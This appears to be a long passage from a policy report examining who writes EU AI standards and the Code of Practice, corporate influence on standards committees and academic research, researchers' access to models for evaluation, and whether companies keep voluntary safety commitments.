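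Both countries can draw on experts who would not leave a university for a government job, and those experts can usually publish their work. But a university laboratory is a poor place for classified work, and a company may hesitate to send an unreleased model to several campuses. Canada's government channel could take on some of that work, while India's hub would have to do it itself or find a partner with secure facilities.

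### Are academics too slow?

Academic research often takes years to reach a journal, and a new model may be out of date by then. Even the International AI Safety Report, which is annual, soon falls behind because AI abilities grow so fast. Its 2026 edition says that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. The report added two shorter updates in autumn 2025 to try to keep up.

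The Code of Practice is better evidence, because its drafters had a deadline. The AI Act required it by 2 May 2025, which IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called a very ambitious timeline. The Code appeared ten weeks late, but three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. Drafting took a little over nine months, whereas EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to its citation. The comparison somewhat favours the scientists, because they didn't need national delegations to agree, but it shows that academics can work quickly when they have a deadline and the authority to finish.

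The Scientific Panel was much too late for its first task. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission gained its full powers a year later. But it did not appoint the members until June 2026, two months before that period ended. Applications had closed the previous September, so the Commission's selection process caused the delay.

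Keeping the Code up to date may be harder than writing it. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. That is not much slower than the companies' revisions of their own frameworks, but each review needs the Commission to organise it and experts to give their time again.

### Do they know how to run large systems?

A researcher who has never run a service for millions of people may not know which safeguards fail under heavy use, or how long it takes to change a data centre's security. They could therefore draft a rule that looks simple but is expensive to follow and achieves little. Before the AI Office chose the chairs, the opinion piece in Euronews argued that they would need practical experience of running international committees as well as expertise in the models.

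The AI Office answered part of this objection by choosing chairs for the safety chapter who had worked in industry and government as well as universities. Rajkumar had helped set up an institute that tests frontier models. The companies also explained their practical problems in the workshops.

The chapter itself leaves room for engineers to disagree. For each security measure, it gives a goal and a way to reach it. For example, a company must prevent people from copying an unreleased model to devices the company does not manage, and the suggested method is to control access and set off an alert when someone tries to copy the model. A company whose computers work differently can use another method if it meets the same goal and explains the choice to the AI Office.

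This flexibility only works if officials can tell a good alternative from a bad one. The chairs therefore called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and advised the Commission to copy Britain by seeking out technical experts and paying them well above normal government rates. Volunteers with university jobs can write the rules in nine months, but the office needs its own staff to read the companies' reports every week.

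## Does company influence change what the standards say?

Critics of AI standards often make three claims without separating them: companies supply most of the people who write the standards, companies get the text they want, and the text protects people less as a result. Even if companies do supply most of the writers, their engineers might disagree with each other or fail to persuade the European Commission. A text that companies wanted could also still be a good one.

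The claims also need different evidence. A membership list that gave everyone's employer, and every consultant's clients, would show who takes part. To find out whether companies get their way, a researcher would have to follow proposals from draft to draft and count how often companies lost as well as won. Judging safety requires a comparison with a realistic alternative. For example, a researcher could take recruitment software that marks down women and see whether the bias test companies preferred or the one they opposed was better at detecting the problem.

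### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the EU AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, therefore made its own for its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom those people described as members, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. They identified 143 people.

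| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society organisations | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent of the listed members, but the list is far from complete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300. If there were 300 members, the true share could in theory be anywhere from 26 to 78 percent, depending on who the missing members were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants may be more likely to do so, since they have a business reason to advertise their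 expertise.

In February 2026, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. A year earlier, it had acknowledged that industry was in the majority. The newer figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The Commission did not say how many members had answered, and the results are on a platform that only members can use.

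The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. Many consultants could describe themselves as independent. If all 24 in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample did so, the share of people outside companies would rise from 45 to 62 percent. The dispute is therefore partly about how to count consultants, which depends on who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, but consultants don't have to declare their clients.

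The count is weaker evidence for the report's larger complaint, that "Big Tech" dominates. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields as varied as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American firms, about as many as came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the count. A German maker of medical devices and an American cloud company may want different things from a standard, so treating all 54 company representatives as one bloc is misleading.

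### Why a head count can mislead

National delegations vote on the text, so where a company's experts sit matters more than how many it has. A company with one expert in each of ten countries can argue its case in ten delegations, rather than the one it could influence with ten experts in the same country. A multinational can do this because it can join the national standards body wherever it has a branch, while a small German firm would normally join only the German one. Someone with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting at which people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

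The few national bodies that publish their membership have a similar balance to JTC 21. Experts representing companies' interests made up 56 percent of France's AI committee, 50 percent of Britain's and 58 percent of the Netherlands', according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Civil society accounted for 4 percent of the French committee and two of the British committee's 89 members.

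Even these lists show little about who does the work. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Large firms can pay an employee to be one of those writers. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed. One JTC 21 expert thought a head could still make a difference by supporting that position half-heartedly or by asking a question at the right moment.

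Small organisations find it harder to take part in standards work. One non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents. In the survey behind the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, academics or groups such as trade unions take part in national standards work.

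### What insiders say about influence

Interviews are the main source on how companies use their attendance to gain influence. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed experts for *Inclusive AI governance* and found that the time and specialist knowledge needed for standards work kept many civil society groups out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, and thirteen described direct advocacy.

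The easiest way to set a standards committee's agenda is to supply the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will have to change. Others can then object to particular clauses, but the discussion starts from the company's text.

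International standards can give companies the same advantage. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ones from ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of these international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, said that lobbying often limited the international texts to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. Recommendations are of little use for the AI Act, since a firm can gain a presumption of conformity only by meeting requirements.

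These accounts agree and describe a plausible process. But they come from people who chose to talk, often anonymously and often to a campaign group that later filed a complaint on the subject. The interviews show how a company could influence a standard, but not how often companies succeed. Particular disputes are better evidence of that.

### Two disputes that companies lost

JTC 21's choice of a quality management standard is the best-documented case. According to the expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for its quality management work. If JTC 21 had chosen ISO/IEC 42001, companies that already followed it would have had little more to do.

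The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through the text line by line to decide what to keep in its own standard, EN 18286.

The definition of risk caused a separate fight. ISO and IEC standards are expected to share a common definition of risk as risk to the organisation. For the recruitment firm, discrimination would then matter mainly because it might lead to lawsuits or lost customers, and the firm could weigh that danger against the profit from selling the software sooner. The AI Act, however, is concerned with risks to the applicants. The same expert said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up at JTC 21 as part of a law.

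The companies may still have gained time. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the fight over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Late standards were one reason the EU later postponed its high-risk rules. But nobody has produced evidence that companies sought the delay, and it also hurt firms that wanted legal certainty.

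In both disputes the Commission could cite the Act, which clearly protects people's health, safety and rights, not company profits. The Act sets no limit on the gap between the shares of men and women that software shortlists, so the Commission would have less to cite if companies pushed for a lenient one. Companies are therefore likely to have the most influence where the law is vaguest, which is also where firms most need a standard.

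### The case for having companies in the room

The Commission called the industry majority a "functional feature" of technical standards. It argued that turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes people who know how the products work, and that private firms are the main users of the result. These are good reasons to have company engineers on the committee, but they don't explain why the engineers should be able to take part without the public knowing whom they work for.

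Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules on balance and openness similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that requiring this declaration would shut out every company that sells AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That objection is sound, but it applies only to a ban on conflicts of interest and not to disclosure, which would exclude nobody. A Microsoft engineer could keep her seat and disclose her employer, and a consultant could name his clients.

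Officials can also point to the positions that other interest groups hold. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all five working groups. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of every kind, and ETUC about €366,000. A single large technology company could easily outspend both, but the grants pay for people who know the procedure and attend regularly.

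These groups' effect on the standards is less clear. Those who took part told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. According to ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, had submitted documents to the working groups by September 2024, but this does not show that the text changed. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the effect would be clear only after the votes. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has an optional annex on consulting the people a system affects, which is the sort of provision these groups ask for.

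CEN and CENELEC say they have been more open about AI than usual. They run a website on JTC 21 and help circulate ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers in early 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) also describes the task group's plan for indicators that working groups could use to measure their own inclusiveness. If published regularly, these indicators could show whether the balance was improving, but not whose proposals the drafters accepted.

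### The Code of Practice from draft to draft

Influence should be easier to see in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because its chairs published three drafts before the final text. Companies tried to change it. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object.

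Campaigners argue that companies also had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, used interviews and lobbying papers to argue that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, Euronews reported. The separate workshops for model developers are the clearest example. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published in June 2025 shortly before the final text, said that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. The two campaign groups also prepared a complaint that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

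It is hard to show that companies' access changed the text. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies had to treat as systemic. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final text does not include it among the four risks that every company must assess. This change was a loss for people worried about bias, and it followed heavy lobbying. But it came months before the late access that Nemitz and Oueslati describe, so that access cannot explain it.

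The chairs may also have decided on their own that a chapter for a handful of the most advanced models should concentrate on catastrophes and leave bias to the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Several of them had worked on catastrophic risk for years. Without a record of why the chairs made the change, an outsider cannot tell whether they gave in to companies or followed their own judgment.

Outside assessment fared better, as both the third draft and the final text require it before release, with exceptions. Companies stood to benefit from those exceptions, but there are also practical reasons for them, because qualified evaluators are scarce and testing a near-copy of a safe model would waste their time. If companies had controlled the drafting, they would probably have cut free access for independent evaluators after release and the ban on retaliating against them. Meta objected to the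 final text and refused to sign it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. The group argued that the Commission had not done enough to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The legal argument starts from two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, described in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must keep the work of the standards bodies under "detailed monitoring". In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the finished texts. The court did not decide whether the public also has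 a right to see minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that publishing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said it could not have released the names of the experts' employers anyway, because the members' platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission, which is responsible for monitoring the committee, therefore lacked the information to check which companies had employees on it.

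The commercial argument is stronger for withholding drafts than for withholding names. Someone who can read a nearly finished standard for free might not buy it, but learning that four of the drafters worked for IBM would not stop anyone from buying it. CEN and CENELEC could also protect their experts' privacy by publishing how many people each employer has in each delegation, without naming anyone. Those counts would be enough to show whether seven delegations had members from the same company.

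In April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, accepted that the Commission had explained its monitoring and its efforts to include more groups. But according to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, important questions about transparency remained, including whether the Commission had any legal means to require more of it.

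Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, the EU's term for poor or improper administration. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. However, Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open about their procedures, and suggested ways to do so.

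The Commission can say that its safeguards passed an independent review, and the campaigners can say that the Ombudsman shared their concern about secrecy. But the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, not whether companies had weakened any clause. By October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standards, as Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. EU legislators could use it to require, rather than just encourage, the standards bodies to disclose who takes part.

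### Are the standards less safe as a result?

Little is known about safety so far, because EN 18286 is the only finished standard and the rules it supports do not apply yet. Nobody has been able to compare products that follow it with products that don't.

The two disputes at JTC 21 give some reason for concern, since the text that large companies wanted would have protected people less than the one the EU adopted. But company engineers can also make a standard safer by pointing out that a test is easy to cheat or measures the wrong thing. The bias standard will reveal more about company influence than EN 18286, because it involves more money and more disagreement about what is fair. Outsiders could tell from the published text if its drafters chose a test too small to detect a gap reliably, but they would need the minutes to find out who had asked for it.

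The claim about numbers has the best support of the three. Companies and their consultants probably made up about half of JTC 21 in early 2025, and half or more of the three national committees whose members researchers could count, although American technology companies were a small part of the total. The claim that companies get their way is only partly supported. They often supply the first draft and can argue in several delegations at once, but they lost both of the well-documented disputes at JTC 21. There is no good evidence yet that their influence has made a finished AI standard less safe.

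## Can universities judge companies that fund them and control access to the models?

Many academics depend on the AI companies they study for grants, access to models and computing power, or their next job. This gives them a stake in the result, but the argument for letting scientists check AI companies assumes they have none. Each kind of dependence can distort the evidence even if every researcher is honest.

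A company can shift a field's findings by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 100 researchers study whether recruitment software treats women unfairly. Half use a method that tends to find large gaps between men and women, and half use one that tends to find small gaps. A company gives grants to the second half, who then hire more students and publish twice as many papers as the others. The share of papers reporting a small gap rises from a half to two-thirds, although nobody has changed a result. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

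If a company lets researchers question a model but not examine its internal workings, they may honestly report that they found no danger when deeper tests would have revealed one. Career hopes can also affect research. A doctoral student who wants to work for a developer may choose a topic less awkward for the company without anyone asking her to.

### How common company ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known early count of professors funded by large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could trace, 77 (52 percent) had ever received a grant or award from one of these companies. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 had, and the number rose to 32 when past jobs and company money for graduate study were included.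 Another 118 professors' funding could not be traced. If none of them had received company money, the overall share would fall from 52 to 29 percent. The paper did not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone.

Universities also have far less money for AI than companies do. Drawing on a 2023 study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports that Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, roughly what US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. In image recognition, company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies were producing 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024.

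More recent studies count ties to companies in published papers, and their results depend heavily on what they count. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for funding that papers acknowledged. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked for authors who listed a company as their affiliation. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

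| Papers | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 49,811 at leading AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Acknowledged company funding | 10% in 2018–2022 |
| 58,687 on language processing, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% overall, more than a third in 2024 |
| 295 on social media in leading journals | Any author's job, funding or collaboration within the past three to five years | 49% |

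None of these counts covers AI safety research on its own. The social media study is still useful because social media researchers also depend on companies for data, and because it checked what authors had disclosed. Only 20 percent of the papers mentioned any company tie. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a company tie. Editors with recent company ties handled a third of the papers assigned to academic editors, and none of the published papers disclosed this. The true figures are probably higher, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years of company funding listed on the editors' CVs.

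### Topics and conclusions

Some evidence suggests that researchers with company ties study different topics from other researchers. In the social media study, these ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company support had changed what researchers studied or had gone to people already studying those topics.

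In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Companies increasingly concentrated on making models follow instructions and testing them before release, and left research on bias to the universities. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and problems such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation. The comparison suggests which topics could suffer if academics followed the companies' interests. It doesn't show whether they do, because the study didn't compare academics who take company money with those who don't.

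None of these studies tested whether company money changes what AI researchers conclude, but there is good evidence that it changes conclusions in medicine. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* cites a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of medical evidence, which found that studies sponsored by a drug or device's manufacturer reached favourable conclusions more often than others. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of nutrition research, which found that the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high when industry paid for all of the work.

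AI research might be less vulnerable than drug research, since anyone with an account can repeat a test on a public chatbot, while few people can repeat a drug trial. But they can repeat the test only while the company keeps that version of the model available, and some choices that affect a conclusion don't look like errors.

Meta's studies of its own platform have used statistical standards that are each defensible but together make benefits easier to find than harms. In one experiment, part of its work with outside academics on the 2020 US election, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who stopped using the platform. The p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, was 0.015, well below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers followed good practice by correcting for the many effects they had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076,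 and they reported no significant effect. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta had used a cut-off of 0.1 in research on whether its platform improved people's well-being.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. A more direct test would be to give the same model and question to teams with and without company funding and compare their verdicts.

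### What each level of access allows

Researchers can only report what they can test, whatever their funding. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data. The last column of the table applies these levels to a language model that ranks job applicants.

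| Access | What the researcher gets | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface (black-box) | The model's answers | Send in pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results |
| Deeper interface (grey-box) | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible answer | Detect a slight preference for men even when it doesn't change the decision, and so manage with fewer applications |
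| Weights (white-box) | The model's full workings, and the ability to retrain it | Look for signs that the model infers sex from other details, such as hobbies |
| Internal documents (outside-the-box) | Source code, training data and the company's own test results | Find out whether the company already knew about the problem |

A university can therefore judge the recruitment software fairly well through the public interface, provided the company allows enough queries. It could submit 5,000 applications from each sex and measure the gap without help. Outsiders already do much of this sort of work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that reported on models' social impacts after release, and 211 came entirely from third parties.

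Dangerous abilities are harder to judge from outside. If a public chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may be unable to help, or a filter may be blocking the answer. Before release, a company can give testers a version without such safeguards and let them read the model's reasoning. Even then, testers may miss an ability that would appear if they could retrain the model or examine its internal states. Tests without that deeper access, known as black-box tests, are therefore better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out.

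Evaluators also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, most tests should be given at least 20 working days, but evaluators need only have "appropriate" access, a term the Code does not define. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a model far more capable than earlier ones.

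Developers still decide who gets what access to their models, and they rarely grant more than black-box access. Strauss and colleagues say that companies typically require academics who work with them to get approval before publishing. This threatens independence more than a grant does, because the company can block a finding after seeing it.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access to their models. Outsiders can use answer probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and someone who can retrain a model could remove its safeguards. Evaluators who work for several developers might reveal one company's secrets to another. A controlled interface can reduce these risks by letting researchers run deeper tests without copying the weights.

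### Legal protection for outside testers

Even researchers who use only the public interface may break a company's terms, for example by asking a chatbot how to make a weapon to test whether it will answer. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, in effect threatening researchers with bans or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter that March asking for protection.

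*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments by companies to protect people who test their models in good faith and follow established practice for reporting flaws. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these testers, and under a technical one it would not close their accounts for the testing. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time let the company alone judge good faith, which the proposal would not allow. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, none of the seven developers examined in the paper offered full protection.

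Companies have since taken some steps in this direction. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reward schemes for reporting software flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. In March OpenAI (2026) began using a public reward scheme to collect reports of safety problems that are not security flaws.

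The leading developers still keep much of the control. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes how OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work. For its reward scheme on biological risks, OpenAI chooses among applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find, but wants notice first so it can coordinate the timing. A short delay is reasonable if a flaw could help an attacker, but harder to justify for a finding that a model ranks women lower than men.

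Academics have little legal right of access. The European Commission can demand documents and test models, but professors cannot use those powers. The closest thing to a right of access is the commitment in the Code of Practice to give independent evaluators free access after release, but it binds only the companies that signed the safety chapter, and only for their most advanced models.

### Careers

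Almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, according to Brookings. Companies have increased their hiring of AI professors eightfold since 2006. Many people who might evaluate a developer's model therefore have reason to consider working for that developer.

Longpre said in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that researchers outside the elite fear losing their accounts and may also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies. His account is plausible, but nobody has measured how often such worries change what people study or publish.

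People also change jobs in the middle of a project. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), which scores developers on how open they are, discloses in a footnote that a contributor started work at Google in October 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, and the footnote lets readers judge for themselves.

Universities put pressure on researchers too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with researchers about AI that could do AI research. One participant said that people who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly. An academic with no company ties might therefore avoid raising a serious risk because colleagues found it embarrassing.

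### The case for close ties

Working with companies lets academics do research they could not afford alone. Bosten and Kleinberg give the example of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers from Facebook and the University of Washington published in 2019. The team retrained BERT, an earlier Google model, for longer and on about ten times as much text. They found that Google had trained BERT too little to show what its design could do. This finding is useful for comparing models, since a design can look worse only because its developer trained it less. The training used about a thousand specialised chips, far more than most university groups could use.

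RoBERTa supports the claim that partnerships produce better methods. It is weaker evidence that they produce independent judgement, because the fault it found was in a rival's model and Facebook had no reason to object.

Company employees sometimes publish findings that embarrass the industry. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial recognition systems had gender and racial biases. Gebru later moved to Google and left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her for refusing to retract it, while Google said she had resigned. Tenured professors have more protection than company employees, even if a company pays for some of their research.

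Academics with company funding can also criticise the industry. The Brookings article warns about the power of companies over AI research, and the MIT project behind it has grants from Microsoft and IBM. These grants do not make the article wrong. A rule against company grants would exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

### Disclosure

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice had to declare their interests, but the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, did not require authors to submit a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in early 2025. They proposed adding a simple statement or tick box to the paper submission process.

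Policy papers should also have to disclose their authors' company affiliations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on how to base AI policy on science did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

A good disclosure form would ask about more than money. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, also covers free computing and model access, past jobs, shares and family ties. The researchers answered that a Swiss public grant had paid for their model access, at a cost of about $70, so some useful tests are evidently cheap enough to do without company help.

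The social media study shows that declarations are unreliable when nobody checks them. Journals could check them against public records, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did, but even an accurate declaration does not end the dependence on company support. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore favour ending or severely limiting financial ties.

### Pooled funds

Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let others choose the projects, so that no researcher would need to please a particular company. Whether this works depends on who chooses. American tobacco companies set up a research council in 1954 with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million, mostly on research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla report that lawyers usually made the decisions and rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

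An arrangement in mathematics keeps the donor further from the research. In October 2026 OpenAI gave money to the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, for independently run work on AI-produced results, according to *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026). OpenAI also said that outside groups of mathematicians studying its results would reach their own conclusions. An advisory group of mathematicians had warned that companies could favour people who shared their priorities when choosing who interprets AI results. The arrangement is too new to judge, and it has only one donor. A fund for safety research would also need to support projects that might damage its donors, which a fund for mathematics rarely has to do.

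### Public computing

Public computing would let universities run large experiments without asking a company for chips. In 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, less than a third of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. Canada already had a national computing service for academics, but in the years before 2023 it could meet only about 20 percent of the demand for AI training chips.

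Universities do not need to match the companies' spending, because testing a model takes much less computing than training one. With enough chips, they could download a model with public weights, examine its internal states and retrain it without permission. They could use this work to develop better tests and teach students to use them. But they could not look inside closed models, which include many of the most capable ones. They would also have to keep their staff, and Brookings recommends better-paid academic posts, like those Canada funds through its research chairs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for public laboratories that are financially and administratively independent of industry. It also calls for legal help for academics who work with companies, since companies usually have the stronger bargaining position.

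### Access through governments

A government institute is more likely than a university to get deep access to closed models. By mid-2026 the American institute had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and 11 jurisdictions had set up institutes or similar bodies, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. These agreements give the institutes' own staff access, but an institute could also run tests designed by academics. A university team might write a test for a hidden hacking ability, have the institute run it on an unreleased model in a secure building, and receive the results without handling the weights.

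The academics would then depend on the institute, which can withhold its findings, as well as on the company, which can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. An agreement would have to guarantee the academics access to each major model and let them publish, with publication delayed only for genuine security reasons. A company could still refuse to sign unless the law required it to give access.

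## Do companies do what the standards ask?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and tell the public about the models' limits. Nine more had joined them by July 2024. The government created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises, so outsiders have had to check, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

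### How outsiders score a promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, split into 30 yes-or-no items. They gathered each company's own documents up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each item its documents showed it had done.

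One item concerns the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. The White House gave no test for this, so the researchers wrote one. A company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection earned the point because they included the team's assessment in their pre-launch work and let the team use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did not earn it. They may have had capable teams, but the researchers found no document that showed this.

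Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. The companies earned about half of all the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. "Protecting children", for example, could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or watching how young children use a chatbot. The whole team then discussed and settled each disputed score.

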